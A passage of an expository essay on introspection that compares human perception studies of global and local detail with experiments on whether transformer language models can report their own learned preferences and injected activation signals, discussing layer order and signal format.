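In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Conscious Vision Proceeds from Global to Local Content in Goal-Directed Tasks* (Campana, Rebollo and colleagues, 2016), people reported the overall orientation of a texture slightly sooner than that of its short lines. Because the lines themselves formed the larger pattern, the experiment avoids Kimchi's objection to Navon's letters.

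Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields contained information about the overall orientation early on, whichever orientation people had to report. When people could choose which orientation to report, they mostly reported the overall one. Those who did so more often and faster also did better on the task about overall orientation, but there was no such link for the individual lines.

*Low-Level Information and High-Level Perception* (Nahum, Nelken and Ahissar, 2008) found that people can also fail to use details present in the early stages of hearing. Listeners heard Hebrew words in noise. In some trials, the word's sound wave was inverted in one ear while the noise was the same in both, a cue that early stages of hearing can use to separate the word from the noise. The table shows how much quieter the word could be when the cue was present.

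| Task | Words that sound alike | Words that sound different |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two words played | 9.1 decibels | 10.2 decibels |
| Judge the word's meaning | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| Say which word played, with cued and uncued trials mixed | 3.6 | 9.0 |

The tasks were about equally hard without the cue, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop for similar words. Nahum and colleagues argue that people can return to low-level detail only under favourable conditions, such as a simple task with the same cue on every trial. In vision, *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection* suggests that the brain uses feedback only when a scene is too complex for the first upward pass of processing.

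A brief glance gives people more than the gist. Chuyin, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, showed people pictures for 67, 133 or 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and asked for up to five words about each one. They scored each word's specificity by how much more often people used it for that picture than for the other 419, on a scale from 0.5 (not at all specific) to 1 (completely specific). The average was 0.90. After seeing one picture for 67 milliseconds, six of ten viewers typed "eiffel-tower", and nobody used the word for any other picture.

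This measure gives high scores to words that are specific to a picture, which are not always details, since "street" and "city" scored close to 1 for some pictures. The measure also leaves out any word that only one person typed, so it can't show how often people report a detail that isn't there. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that people can report only the gist after a short glance.

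### Why a transformer is not in the same position

A transformer has no counterpart to this feedback within a single pass, because no layer can send anything to an earlier one. Later layers could imitate feedback only by learning to repeat the work of earlier ones, and the failures that Biran and colleagues studied suggest that they often can't.

Later tokens partly offset the limits imposed by processing order. The early layers at a new token can read what the early layers computed at previous tokens, so a model asked a question at the end of a text can retrieve details about its beginning. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a model's answers still reflected an injection that had ended before the question. Similarly, line length appeared among Claude's reportable concepts only when researchers asked for it.

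According to reverse hierarchy theory, people find early details the hardest to report because report starts at the top of the processing hierarchy. In a transformer, by contrast, early details have more layers left after them than late results do. The human findings show that a system can hold a detail without being able to report it, but they don't support the claim that transformers fail to report something because too few layers remain.

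### Training a model to report its own preferences

If the architecture fixed how accurately a model could report about itself, practice would not improve its reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which flat Macbeth would buy. Each character's choices depended on five features, such as ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

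The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them. Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that guided the choices.

| Preferences and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
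|---|---|---|
| Taught preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Taught preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For GPT-4o's taught preferences, the reports accounted for 29% of the variation in the weights before practice (a correlation of 0.54) and 55% after it. Practice on Macbeth's weights gives no information about another character's random weights, so the models must already have held information they weren't reporting. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

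Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning a preference may also have taught the models to describe themselves as having it. The experiment favours the reporting-path explanation, but practice changes a model's weights, so it may also have changed where or how the model stores its preferences.

### Training a model to report disturbances

Training also helps with injected signals. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that small models trained to locate an altered sentence also became better at judging which of two injections was stronger, without training on that task. Training with injections at random layers worked better than training only at layer 3. Models can apparently learn to use signals injected at a range of depths, though training at one depth doesn't fully carry over to the others. Training on random noise instead of concept vectors did not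 produce a skill that generalised.

Models can develop some of this ability without special training. Rubin and colleagues describe a study by Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), who found that OLMo models learned during ordinary pretraining to locate random noise, or randomly switched-off units, in their activations.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the directions in the activations linked to refusing requests substantially increased detection. Adding a single learned vector also increased it. Neither change gave the model extra layers. This supports the view that the default "no" hides information the model could otherwise report, although the results apply more clearly to detection than to naming.

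### Where a preference sits in the network

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) provide the best evidence that order matters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, they repeated the experiment with fictional characters on open models. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer, but never trained the models to report.

Qwen3-32B's choices became accurate long before its reports of them did. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

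To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapters one layer at a time. The later version responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the first version did, which suggests the preferences had moved towards the start of the network. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words.

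They tested this by choosing where a smaller model could store its preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and with adapters on all of them it never learned to report accurately. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported much more accurately and still made choices that fitted the intended weights well. They found that the smaller number of trainable parameters didn't explain the improvement.

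They also estimated how much each layer's adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting in 32 pairs of models. In models with accurate reports, both contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the other models, the contribution to reporting still peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choosing peaked at layer 49. The order explanation predicts this, since nothing the adapter adds at layer 49 can reach layer 38.

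In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, reports ran somewhat opposite to choices. Timing alone doesn't explain this, because a preference that arrives too late should produce reports unrelated to it. The preferences were also simple and newly taught, so the findings may not extend to states that arise in ordinary use.

### Has any study changed only the order?

No study has yet isolated the effect of processing order on what a model can report about itself. Atkinson and colleagues came closest, but they restricted training to early layers, which may change what a model learns as well as where it stores it. Back-patching moves a result to an earlier layer, but the activation is then in a format that layer doesn't normally receive. Looping adds processing after a signal but may also erase the signal.

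Rivera and Africa came closer to isolating the effect of format. Their model, which had learned to detect steering, was much better at detecting a vector added at layer 41 if the vector had first been converted to the form that earlier layers would normally have given it. The same number of layers remained in both cases, so the difference came from the format.

Their result also suggests how order and format may be connected. The layers after 41 could report the signal once it was in the right form, but they couldn't convert it. A late signal may therefore go unreported because it has missed the layers that convert it, even when many others remain. That would also fit OLMo 3's loss of accuracy when the injection moved by only six layers.
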